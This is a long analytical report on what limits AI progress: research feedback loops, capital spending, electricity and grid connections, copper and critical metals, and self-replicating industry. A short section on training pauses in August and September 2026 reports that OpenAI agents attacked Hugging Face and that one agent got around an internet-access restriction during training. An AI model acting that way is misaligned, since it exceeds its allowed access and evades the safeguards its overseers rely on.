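If each ECI point raises research effort by 9 per cent, as they estimate, the first effect is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The other two effects must then add about 0.41 for the total to reach 1. They do so when each ECI point raises income by about 4 per cent, assuming that compute has a 60 per cent weight in research and the supply of data stays the same.

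Whether AI meets that condition depends on whose income one counts. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even if its models gained 16 points in that time, the full gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, revenue rose about 18 per cent per point. That is enough for acceleration through training compute alone, though some of the revenue came from new customers who would have bought the older models too. The world economy would have had to grow by almost 90 per cent over the same 16 points to meet the 4 per cent condition.

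A single company can grow much faster than the economy because it takes customers, investment and chips from others. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this requires its purchases not to raise prices much, and they assume that 1 per cent more income buys 1 per cent more new compute. Neither assumption holds when every laboratory wants more memory at once. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main estimate because they expect these to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

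Shulman argues that computers have not already set off such a loop because they could do so few of the economy's tasks. Historically, each doubling of compute brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, so ten times the compute would bring about 1.6 times the revenue. If AI could replace people in most jobs, he expects each doubling of compute to at least double revenue, just as doubling the workforce can double output once there is enough equipment for everyone.

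In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with loops between fields of research. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can help researchers improve software. Suppose 1 per cent more progress in either field raises yearly improvements in that field by 0.6 per cent and in the other by 0.5 per cent. Each field would slow down on its own, because 0.6 is less than one. But if both advance by 1 per cent, yearly improvements in each rise by 1.1 per cent, so progress accelerates. With many fields, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a table of these effects, a measure of their combined strength, is above one.

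In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity is growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, which can happen in equations but not in a real economy. Bottlenecks did not prevent the singularity as long as AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Forethought had earlier estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, in which AI helps to make more chips of the same kind. The production loop is the most likely to last because a second factory needs no new ideas, but it is also the slowest to start. If each factory takes three years to build and profits from the first round must pay for the second, six years is enough for only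 two rounds. Explosive growth within that time would need much faster construction or much more output from existing plants.

### When spending runs into national income

Investors have had to supply a growing share of the money. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were about $45 billion short, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities and Meta $95 billion, with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their results.

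This has not yet stopped spending plans from growing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. In October, Microsoft had the money but reduced its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

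Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. The $730 billion planned by the four companies is a little over 2 per cent of US national income. If their spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, roughly equal to all current US investment, including housing. If spending levelled off and computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the computing power sold each year would double about every 20 months instead of every nine.

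Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then:

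growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of AI models (the length of tasks they can complete) doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the horizon's doubling time to about 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly released models. Within each family, the algorithms were the same and only the training compute differed. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains seemed to level off at the highest amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive because they tested only two families.

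They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and estimated that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If models had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if the first five doublings took seven months each and later ones took 14, a goal eight doublings away would arrive 21 months late, and a goal ten doublings away would arrive 35 months late.

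The forecast assumes that research labour never limits algorithmic progress, so cheap automated researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. METR's later finding that AI had caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic counts against the assumption. The forecast is therefore better read as an estimate of the effect of a compute slowdown if automation does little to offset it. OpenAI's projection also dates from 2025, before the largest increases in spending plans.

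In the economic models, by contrast, investment could keep growing because AI would raise national income. This would prevent a slowdown only if AI raised growth across the economy within a few years. Higher revenue at AI companies would not be enough if it came at the expense of other businesses.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

For several weeks in 2026, safety decisions held back the most advanced models more than any shortage of chips. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training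 on 20 September, and that the company then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The laboratories could still use many of their chips for other work, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. Buying more chips would not have ended the pauses sooner, because OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

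## Electricity

New chips also need electricity, and a laboratory may wait years for it even when it can easily afford the bill. Most of the disagreement about electricity is about this wait rather than the price of power.

### The price of running a chip

Nvidia's H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load, and the newer GB300 about 1.4. The rest of the server equipment and the cooling also use power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40 per cent of a data centre's power to the AI chips. Each H100 therefore accounts for 0.7 / 0.4, or about 1.75 kilowatts.

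An American household pays 16 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The MishTalk blog post *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* says households pay double the industrial rate, which suggests that a large customer pays about 8 cents. The table uses this rate and assumes hourly costs of $2 to rent an H100, $5 to rent a GB300 and $120 for a researcher.

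| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with cooling and the rest of the site | 1.75 kW | 3.5 kW |
| Electricity per chip-hour | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| Electricity as a share of the chip's rent | 7% | 6% |
| Electricity as a share of the researcher's pay | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chips that one gigawatt supports | 570,000 | 290,000 |

An hour of human research usually takes a machine more than one chip-hour. Opus 5.5 needed about two chip-hours to match an hour of an expert's work on well-defined problems, using about 28 cents of electricity. The 35 to 100 chip-hours in the NanoGPT contest would use $5 to $14 of electricity, a small fraction of $120. For research to use only a cent's worth of electricity, as in Carl Shulman's example, the software would have to finish the work in about four minutes on an H100.

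If the price of electricity tripled, an H100-hour would cost 28 cents more, or 14 per cent of its rent. But a developer whose chips are ready loses more from one month without power than it would pay for a year of electricity. A gigawatt of H100s would rent for about $10 billion a year, or $830 million a month, whereas the electricity to run them all year would cost $700 million.

### How much electricity AI uses

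Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world total. Consumption at data centres that specialise in AI rose by half in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030.

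The IEA's projected tripling of electricity use in five years means growth of about 1.25-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 per cent a year, so the same electricity supports 1.4 times as much computing each year. Together, these rates would allow computing power to grow about 1.7-fold a year, but the computing power of chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the IEA is right, that pace cannot last until 2030 unless efficiency improves much faster. However, the projection already allows for shortages of chips and finance as well as of power, so it does not show that electricity would cause the slowdown.

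By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. That is 1.5 to 1.9 kilowatts for each of the 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents then running or sold, in line with the table.

The largest AI data center by power capacity in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 per cent to these figures. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

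These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. In July it had listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. The trend is probably more reliable than any one figure. Since mid-2024, the record for electric power at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing power every seven. The ratio of computing power to electric power has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the improvement in chip efficiency.

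Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of this electricity goes to research. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same site to experiment, train models and serve customers, and it gives no breakdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 7 gigawatts. If all three used two-thirds of it for research, training and internal work, as Anthropic's compute bill suggests that company did, those uses would take roughly 5 gigawatts at most. This estimate excludes Google and Meta, which also do a great deal of research but use their chips for many other things.

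### Waiting for a connection

Before a large customer or a new power plant can join the grid, the operator simulates how power would flow when demand is highest. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility works out what an upgrade would cost, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. If the developer does, the utility then has to build the upgrade.

Most American grids handle power plants' connection requests in the order they arrive. Works in Progress says this encourages developers to apply early, often for several sites at once, before they have customers. When a project drops out, the grid operator may have to repeat the studies for projects behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for. Applicants have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests made since 2000. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55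 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate queue with similar problems, and a shortage of new power plants can delay them too.

Equipment can also take years to arrive. Large transformers, which need copper and special steel, typically take one to three years from order to delivery, and large gas turbines take two to four, according to *The Great Power Up*, a guide to the power market by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Turbine manufacturers' order books often extend to between 2028 and 2030. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025. Developers can order equipment while they wait for approval, so the delays can overlap, but they risk buying a transformer for a site that never gets a connection.

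A site may also need permits for construction and for air pollution from its generators. Local residents can challenge these permits, and some state and county governments have stopped issuing approvals.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to audit every data centre trying to connect to the state's main grid. The grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large customers. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covered developers' finances, owners, electricity and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic.

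Large customers had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. Drawing that much power all year would use over 4,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Most of these projects were never going to be built. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

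ERCOT's own sorting of projects in September gave a better idea of real demand. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 gigawatts in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from the study. Even the top tier is more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. An audit that removes speculative projects could therefore shorten the wait for serious ones, although they cannot proceed during the audit.

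Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the state's environmental agency had resumed issuing them by 16 November, and that one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. A permit to build does not include a grid connection, and as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approvals, although some headlines said the freeze was over. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December.

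The pause may last much longer. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. However, National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests the August directive may not cover sites that run entirely on their own generators, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region.

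### Local opposition

In an August poll by Embold Research and Heatmap Pro, a service that tracks energy projects, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, opinion was about evenly divided. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro counted at least $260 billion of data-centre investment cancelled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. About half of the projects that met such opposition during the year were cancelled.

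Other counts give different totals. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, covers January to March, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers April to June. Both include delays as well as cancellations. For the third quarter, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives $64 billion of halted investment, half of Heatmap Pro's figure. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned spending, so the totals depend on how each count treats the rest. Heatmap Pro and McLaren both report a rise in cancellations, but the value of blocked and delayed projects fell from $130 billion in Stan's first-quarter count to $68 billion in Tom's Hardware's second-quarter count.

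Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large AI site at about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $260 billion would have paid for almost 9 gigawatts, or nearly a third of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The loss to AI research is smaller than that, because many of the projects were at an early stage and might have failed anyway, and developers can try again elsewhere. But they have fewer places to build. New York also has a moratorium, and in September the board of Loudoun County in Virginia voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

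### Can developers pay to avoid the wait?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, assumes that electricity limits American computing capacity more than any other factor. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects power to limit every future data centre. Works in Progress agrees that power is the main bottleneck but argues that the country has enough electricity and cannot deliver it to new sites quickly. A finance researcher quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* also blames local bottlenecks and fast construction.

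Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that developers will pay whatever it takes to get power sooner, because they spend ten times as much on chips as on power. It considers three main ways to get power sooner.

A data centre that can't get enough power from the grid can burn gas on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Small turbines based on jet engines can be running 18 to 24 months after they are ordered, compared with 36 to 48 months for larger and more efficient plants.

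Another option is to build solar panels and batteries beside the data centre, with some gas for backup. Epoch AI counts five gigawatts of panels as equivalent to one gigawatt of steady supply, and puts the land needed at 30 square kilometres per gigawatt of panels. A one-gigawatt site would therefore need 150 square kilometres, about two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The report that proposed such sites estimates that they would take around two years to complete, but the stages it lists add up to between two and four years.

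Developers can also agree to use less power when demand peaks. Grids have spare capacity most of the time. One study found that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts more if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, or 126 gigawatts more if they cut it by 1 per cent. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee.

None of these options adds much to the cost of a chip-hour. Suppose small turbines cost $2,500 per kilowatt, the developer installs 70 per cent more than it needs, and fuel and upkeep cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose also that solar panels, batteries and backup cost $9,000 for each kilowatt of steady supply. If the developer recovers the whole cost of the equipment within five years, the costs are:

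| Source of power | Time to first power | Power cost per H100-hour | Earlier start that would cover the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | Often several years | $0.14 | – |
| Grid, with 1% less use over the year | Shorter, where the operator allows it | $0.16, including lost chip time | Under 1 month |
| Small gas turbines on site | 18–24 months | $0.26 | 4 months |
| Solar, batteries and backup | 2–4 years | $0.36 | 7 months |

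The last column assumes that the chips are ready and would earn $2 an hour. By early December the Texas pause had lasted four months, so gas turbines that let a developer avoid it would have just about paid for themselves. The developer would have had to order them well before August, though.

Epoch AI is right about price by a wide margin. Its conclusion that power problems will add months rather than years to construction is less secure, because the faster options also have queues. It calculates that GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, could together produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. American buyers have provided 20 to 40 per cent of the large makers' revenue. If they took 30 per cent of the output, used all of it for data centres and installed 50 per cent more capacity than the data centres needed, the turbines would support about 40 gigawatts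 of demand. That is less than half of Epoch AI's high estimate of American power demand for AI in 2030, which is 100 gigawatts.

The IEA expects much less on-site gas power, about 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. It finds that a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses. It also doubts that such plants are clearly faster to build at scale while turbines are scarce. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. Developers could outbid other buyers for turbines, as Epoch AI suggests, but they would still need permits. Colossus 2 drew protests for running 59 turbines without permits.

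Flexible demand has the best combination of speed and cost, but grid operators and regulators must agree to it. Epoch AI itself worries that the estimate of 76 gigawatts may be too optimistic. An advisory report discussed in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* concludes that flexibility can relieve a strained grid, but that the grid still needs firm power, meaning supply available at any time. Flexible demand would not have helped in Texas, where the obstacle was an order from the governor.

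A constant delay in opening sites reduces the amount of computing power but not its growth rate. If every site opened six months late while capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, laboratories would have about 37 per cent less computing power than planned at any moment. Growth slows only while the delays are getting longer. The opposition and moratoriums of 2026, which came after Epoch AI made its argument, may well lengthen them.

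The shortage of high-bandwidth memory suggests that power was not yet the tightest limit in 2026. If developers had more chips than they could power, they would have little reason to compete so hard for memory, yet the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. For now, memory probably limits the total number of chips, while power limits where they can run and delays some of them. If memory makers expand faster than the grid, power could become the main constraint later in the decade.

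### Electricians' and builders' pay

Data centres, substations and on-site power plants need electricians and builders. If a one-gigawatt site took 10,000 worker-years to build, at $150,000 per worker-year including overheads, labour would cost $1.5 billion, or 5 per cent of the $30 billion total. Spread over five years of use, that is about 6 cents per H100-hour.

Doubling everyone's pay would cost another $1.5 billion, which is less than two months' rent on the finished site's chips. If a shortage of electricians would leave those chips idle for six months, the developer could pay up to an extra $500,000 per worker-year and still do better than by waiting. It would rarely have to pay that much, since it could bring in workers from other regions or put some of the chips elsewhere, but it has good reason to outbid people building houses or factories.

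Higher pay draws electricians from other projects much faster than it increases the total number of electricians, because an apprenticeship typically takes four to five years. Some may leave companies that build power lines and substations, which would speed up work on one developer's site but delay another's grid connection.

If pay rose fourfold, construction labour would cost about 24 cents per H100-hour, more than the electricity. A laboratory that had replaced all its researchers with machines would pay for this labour through the rent on its chips. If it took 50 chip-hours to replace one hour of human research, the electricians and builders would cost the laboratory $12 for each hour replaced.

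## Metals, and what stays scarce when machines do the physical work

The rent on a chip also covers the metals in the data centre and the power system. Copper and aluminium carry current and remove heat, and electrical steel forms transformer cores. Chips, lasers and fibre-optic cables contain small amounts of gallium, germanium and tungsten, and the magnets in motors and disk drives contain rare earths. A metal can be scarce because deposits are running out, because new mines take many years to open, or because a government restricts exports.

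### Copper for a year of data centres

A common reference point for copper use in data centres is Microsoft's 80-megawatt site in Chicago. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026), in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, put its copper at 2,100 tonnes, or 26 tonnes per megawatt. Fastmarkets attributes a nearly identical figure, 2,177 tonnes, to industry commentators in 2009. The figure is therefore probably an estimate rather than a measurement, and it predates AI servers.

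S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), a study supported by Google and a group of mining and trading companies, bases its estimates on a site's components instead. It estimates that a typical AI training site uses 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, and 47 in China, where operators install more backup equipment. A site that mines cryptocurrency needs no backup and uses 21.

S&P Global expects companies to add up to 30 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds a year until 2030. At 39 tonnes per megawatt, that would take 1.17 million tonnes of copper a year, or about 4 per cent of the 28 million tonnes the world used in 2025. At the Chicago rate it would take 0.78 million tonnes, or just under 3 per cent. Morgan Stanley forecasts 740,000 tonnes for 2026, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026).

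These figures leave out most of the grid. Press Portal's *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium* (2026) describes a forecast that grid upgrades will make demand for both metals several times larger than estimates based on servers alone. S&P Global expects the power infrastructure for data centres to need about 1 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040.

AI companies could pay far more for copper than they do. At an assumed price of $13,000 a tonne, the copper for a one-gigawatt site would cost $507 million, or 1.7 per cent of the site's $30 billion total. Spread over five years, that is 2 cents per H100-hour. If the price of copper rose tenfold, an H100-hour would cost 18 cents more, and most other buyers would have cut back long before then.

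Copper would become a serious limit only if data centres kept growing at the present pace. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year while chips became 1.4 times as efficient, the power capacity of AI sites would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, capacity would grow by about 250 gigawatts in 2030 alone. Building that much would take almost 10 million tonnes of copper, over a third of present world use, and cost about $7.5 trillion, so developers would probably run short of money first.

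### New mines, scrap and substitutes

The immediate problem with copper is that a new mine typically takes 17 years to open, according to Curation's *IEA warns of looming copper shortage threatens global clean energy transition*. The ore at existing mines is also getting poorer. The Northern Miner's *AI to boost copper demand 50% by 2040* reports S&P Global's forecast that world production will peak at about 33 million tonnes in 2030. S&P Global expects demand to reach 42 million tonnes in 2040 and supply to fall 10 million tonnes short.

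The IEA projects a gap of 25 per cent between expected copper demand and the output of planned mines in 2035. A year earlier it had projected 30 per cent, but new projects have since advanced, particularly in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In practice the price would rise until some buyers used less copper or switched to other materials. The prices of copper, aluminium and tin rose by a third between January 2025 and April 2026. Copper companies increased their investment by 8 per cent in 2025, although investment in critical minerals as a whole fell by 9 per cent.

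Mining companies could also build too much. In four sets of regional figures, Ansar and colleagues found that developers delivered between 38 and 70 per cent of the expected data-centre capacity. They warn that mines planned to supply the announced sites could open when there is a surplus of metal, which would lower prices and discourage the next round of investment.

Engineers can reduce the need for copper much sooner than miners can increase the supply. At a higher voltage, a cable needs less current to deliver the same power. Nvidia proposes to move data centres to 800 volts, which would let the same wire carry 157 per cent more power, according to Andy Home's Reuters column *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*. Adio (2026) cites an industry estimate that the change could cut a site's copper needs by about 45 per cent. That would bring 39 tonnes per megawatt down to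 about 21.

Fibre-optic cables between racks could save another 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables and busbars, though S&P Global says designers prefer copper indoors because it takes up less space and is safer in a fire. Adio expects aluminium to gain share because it is cheaper and quicker to obtain.

Recycling helps less when demand grows quickly, because today's scrap comes from products made when the world used less metal. If demand doubled every ten years and products lasted 20 years, perfect recycling would supply only a quarter of the metal needed. The IEA expects average recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from about 10 per cent to nearly 20 per cent by 2040.

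A shortage of factories limits the supply of electrical transformers more than a shortage of ore does. Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals are aligned so that it loses little energy as its magnetic field changes direction. Only a few companies make it. Ansar and colleagues report that transformers cost two to three times what they did before 2020. Copper makes up only 10 to 15 per cent of a transformer's price, according to the IEA, so even a doubling of the copper price would explain only a small part of that increase. Ansar and colleagues expect new factories to ease the shortage meaningfully by 2027 or 2028.

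### Gallium, germanium and export controls

AI processors are mostly silicon, but the lasers that send data through optical fibres and some power-conversion chips use gallium compounds. Nearly all gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. An alumina refinery needs extra equipment to recover it. If the price of gallium rises, more refineries may install that equipment, but how much bauxite they process will still depend mainly on demand for aluminium.

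The Earth has plenty of gallium. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026), estimates that the world's bauxite resources contain more than a million tonnes, over 1,000 times the 900 tonnes made in 2025. But China made 99 per cent of those 900 tonnes. Plants elsewhere could produce about 120 tonnes a year but made only 9.

The United States used about 19 tonnes of gallium, and the idle plants could in principle produce several times that much. Most of them are in countries that stopped production years ago, such as Kazakhstan in 2013 and Germany in 2016. Gallium costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, which ought to make production in Europe profitable, but the price could collapse if China lifted its controls, so reopening a plant would be risky.

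China began to require export licences for gallium in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024, after Washington widened its restrictions on chip technology. Schnebele's figures suggest that the ban was easy to get around. US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25 tonnes, although the ban was in force until November. The average import price rose about 30 per cent, to $580 a kilogram. At that price, a year's US gallium consumption cost about $11 million.

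China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, which also covers germanium and antimony, to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exporters still need licences and that a separate ban on sales to US military users remains. A pause in China's wider controls on rare earths ends on 10 January. Shortly before the extension, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The supply of these metals to American AI companies therefore depends partly on American policy towards Chinese AI companies.

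Home considers gallium and germanium more likely bottlenecks than copper. This is plausible for a sudden interruption, since a government can stop exports in a day. Germanium is a by-product too, recovered mainly from zinc processing. Manufacturers add it to the glass in fibre-optic cables, so replacing copper cables with fibre increases demand for it. The IEA reports that the fees zinc smelters earn for processing ore have turned negative. If a smelter closes, any germanium it recovered is lost as well.

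The price of tungsten, which chip makers use for tiny electrical contacts, had risen sixfold by early 2026. A chip contains so little tungsten that the increase hardly affects the chip's cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get a metal at all may have to stop production, even if the metal is a small share of its costs. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, yet some carmakers had to cut or halt production when China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025.

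Stockpiling against such interruptions is cheap. The IEA estimates that stocks of 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend more than that on capital projects in half a day. New supply chains for rare-earth magnets would cost about $60 billion over a decade. The money is available, but refineries and magnet factories also need specialised equipment and experienced staff, and only one or two companies supply the equipment for making ultra-pure gallium.

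War can interrupt supplies as suddenly as an export ban. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies of aluminium and sulphur, as well as Qatar's exports of helium, which chip factories use. Refiners turn sulphur into the acid they need to extract copper, nickel and cobalt from some ores, so a closed shipping lane in the Persian Gulf raised the cost of producing metals elsewhere.

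### When industry can copy itself

So far, people have done or supervised most of the work in mines and factories. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman argues that a shortage of workers now limits how useful more factories can be, since a second factory is worth much less than the first if nobody can staff it. In his view, if AI could control robots well enough to do this work, factories could make more factories, robots and power plants, and the whole industrial system would grow as fast as it could copy itself.

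Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek make a similar distinction in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models. In some models, machines replace workers, so an economy can increase its effective labour by building machines. In others, AI also discovers better methods, which speeds up growth further. Shulman's argument about copying does not depend on new discoveries, although he expects many.

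Shulman uses payback times to estimate how long one round of copying would take. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000. If a $100,000 robot did the work of three people who each cost $50,000 a year, it would earn back its price in eight months. Today's robots are seldom this productive because their software is not good enough.

Solar panels provide another estimate. The best ones take less than a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts take about eight months. If all the energy from panels went into making more panels, the doubling time would depend on how many years panels take to generate that much energy and on the delay between using the energy and switching on the new panels. The formula for the growth of chip factories, g = p × e^(−gT), also works here, where T is still the delay and p is now one divided by that number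 of years.

| Energy payback time | Doubling time, no delay | Doubling time, three-month delay | Doubling time, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| Eight months | 5½ months | 7 months | 11 months |
| A tenth of eight months | 17 days | 8 weeks | 4 months |

The table leaves out the energy needed to build the panel factories. Analysts normally spread that energy over all the panels a factory will make in its lifetime, but Shulman points out that the energy per panel is much higher if production has to double in a year.

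He still thinks energy could achieve a doubling time of one month. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and he considers another tenfold improvement plausible. The formula implies that a tenfold improvement would not be enough. New panels would also have to start generating electricity within about four weeks of when energy is used to make them, including the time for mining, shipping and installation.

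Shulman's evidence that physical systems can copy themselves this quickly comes from biology. Duckweed can double in a couple of days, and some cyanobacteria in 12 hours. These examples show that physics allows fast copying, but they are a weak guide to how soon engineers could achieve it. Duckweed builds itself from water, air and dissolved minerals, while self-copying machines would need chips that take three months to manufacture.

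In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought proposes a slower sequence. AI would start by directing human workers, which could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Doubling times of days or weeks would require nanotechnology, machines that build on a molecular scale. A one-year doubling time fits the middle of the table much better than Shulman's one month, and a laboratory could plan around it, since its supply of AI chips already doubles every nine months.

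### Ore, sunlight, land and heat

An industry that doubled every year would soon use up the best ores. Shulman replies that cheap energy and better mining technology make poorer ores worth mining, which is why earlier predictions of exhaustion did not come true. If the copper content of ore falls from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, producing a tonne of copper means processing 400 tonnes of rock instead of 100. But if energy and robots cost a quarter as much, the metal need not become more expensive.

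If materials remain available, Shulman expects the final limits on Earth to be sunlight, the space for panels, and waste heat. He estimates the limit on energy as follows:

1. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times as much as people now use.
2. Very efficient panels might harvest 5 to 10 per cent of it, or at least 10^16 watts.
3. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 1.25 million watts each, which he rounds to a million.
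4. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If computers become as efficient as the brain, a million watts can run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person alive.

A million watts per person could run 50,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each, or 10,000 robots at 100 watts each, which is as much as a human body uses. Splitting the power evenly would give each person 25,000 brain-equivalents and 5,000 robots. If all the power went to brain-equivalents and they worked around the clock all year at $100 an hour, their work would be worth about $44 billion a year at today's wages.

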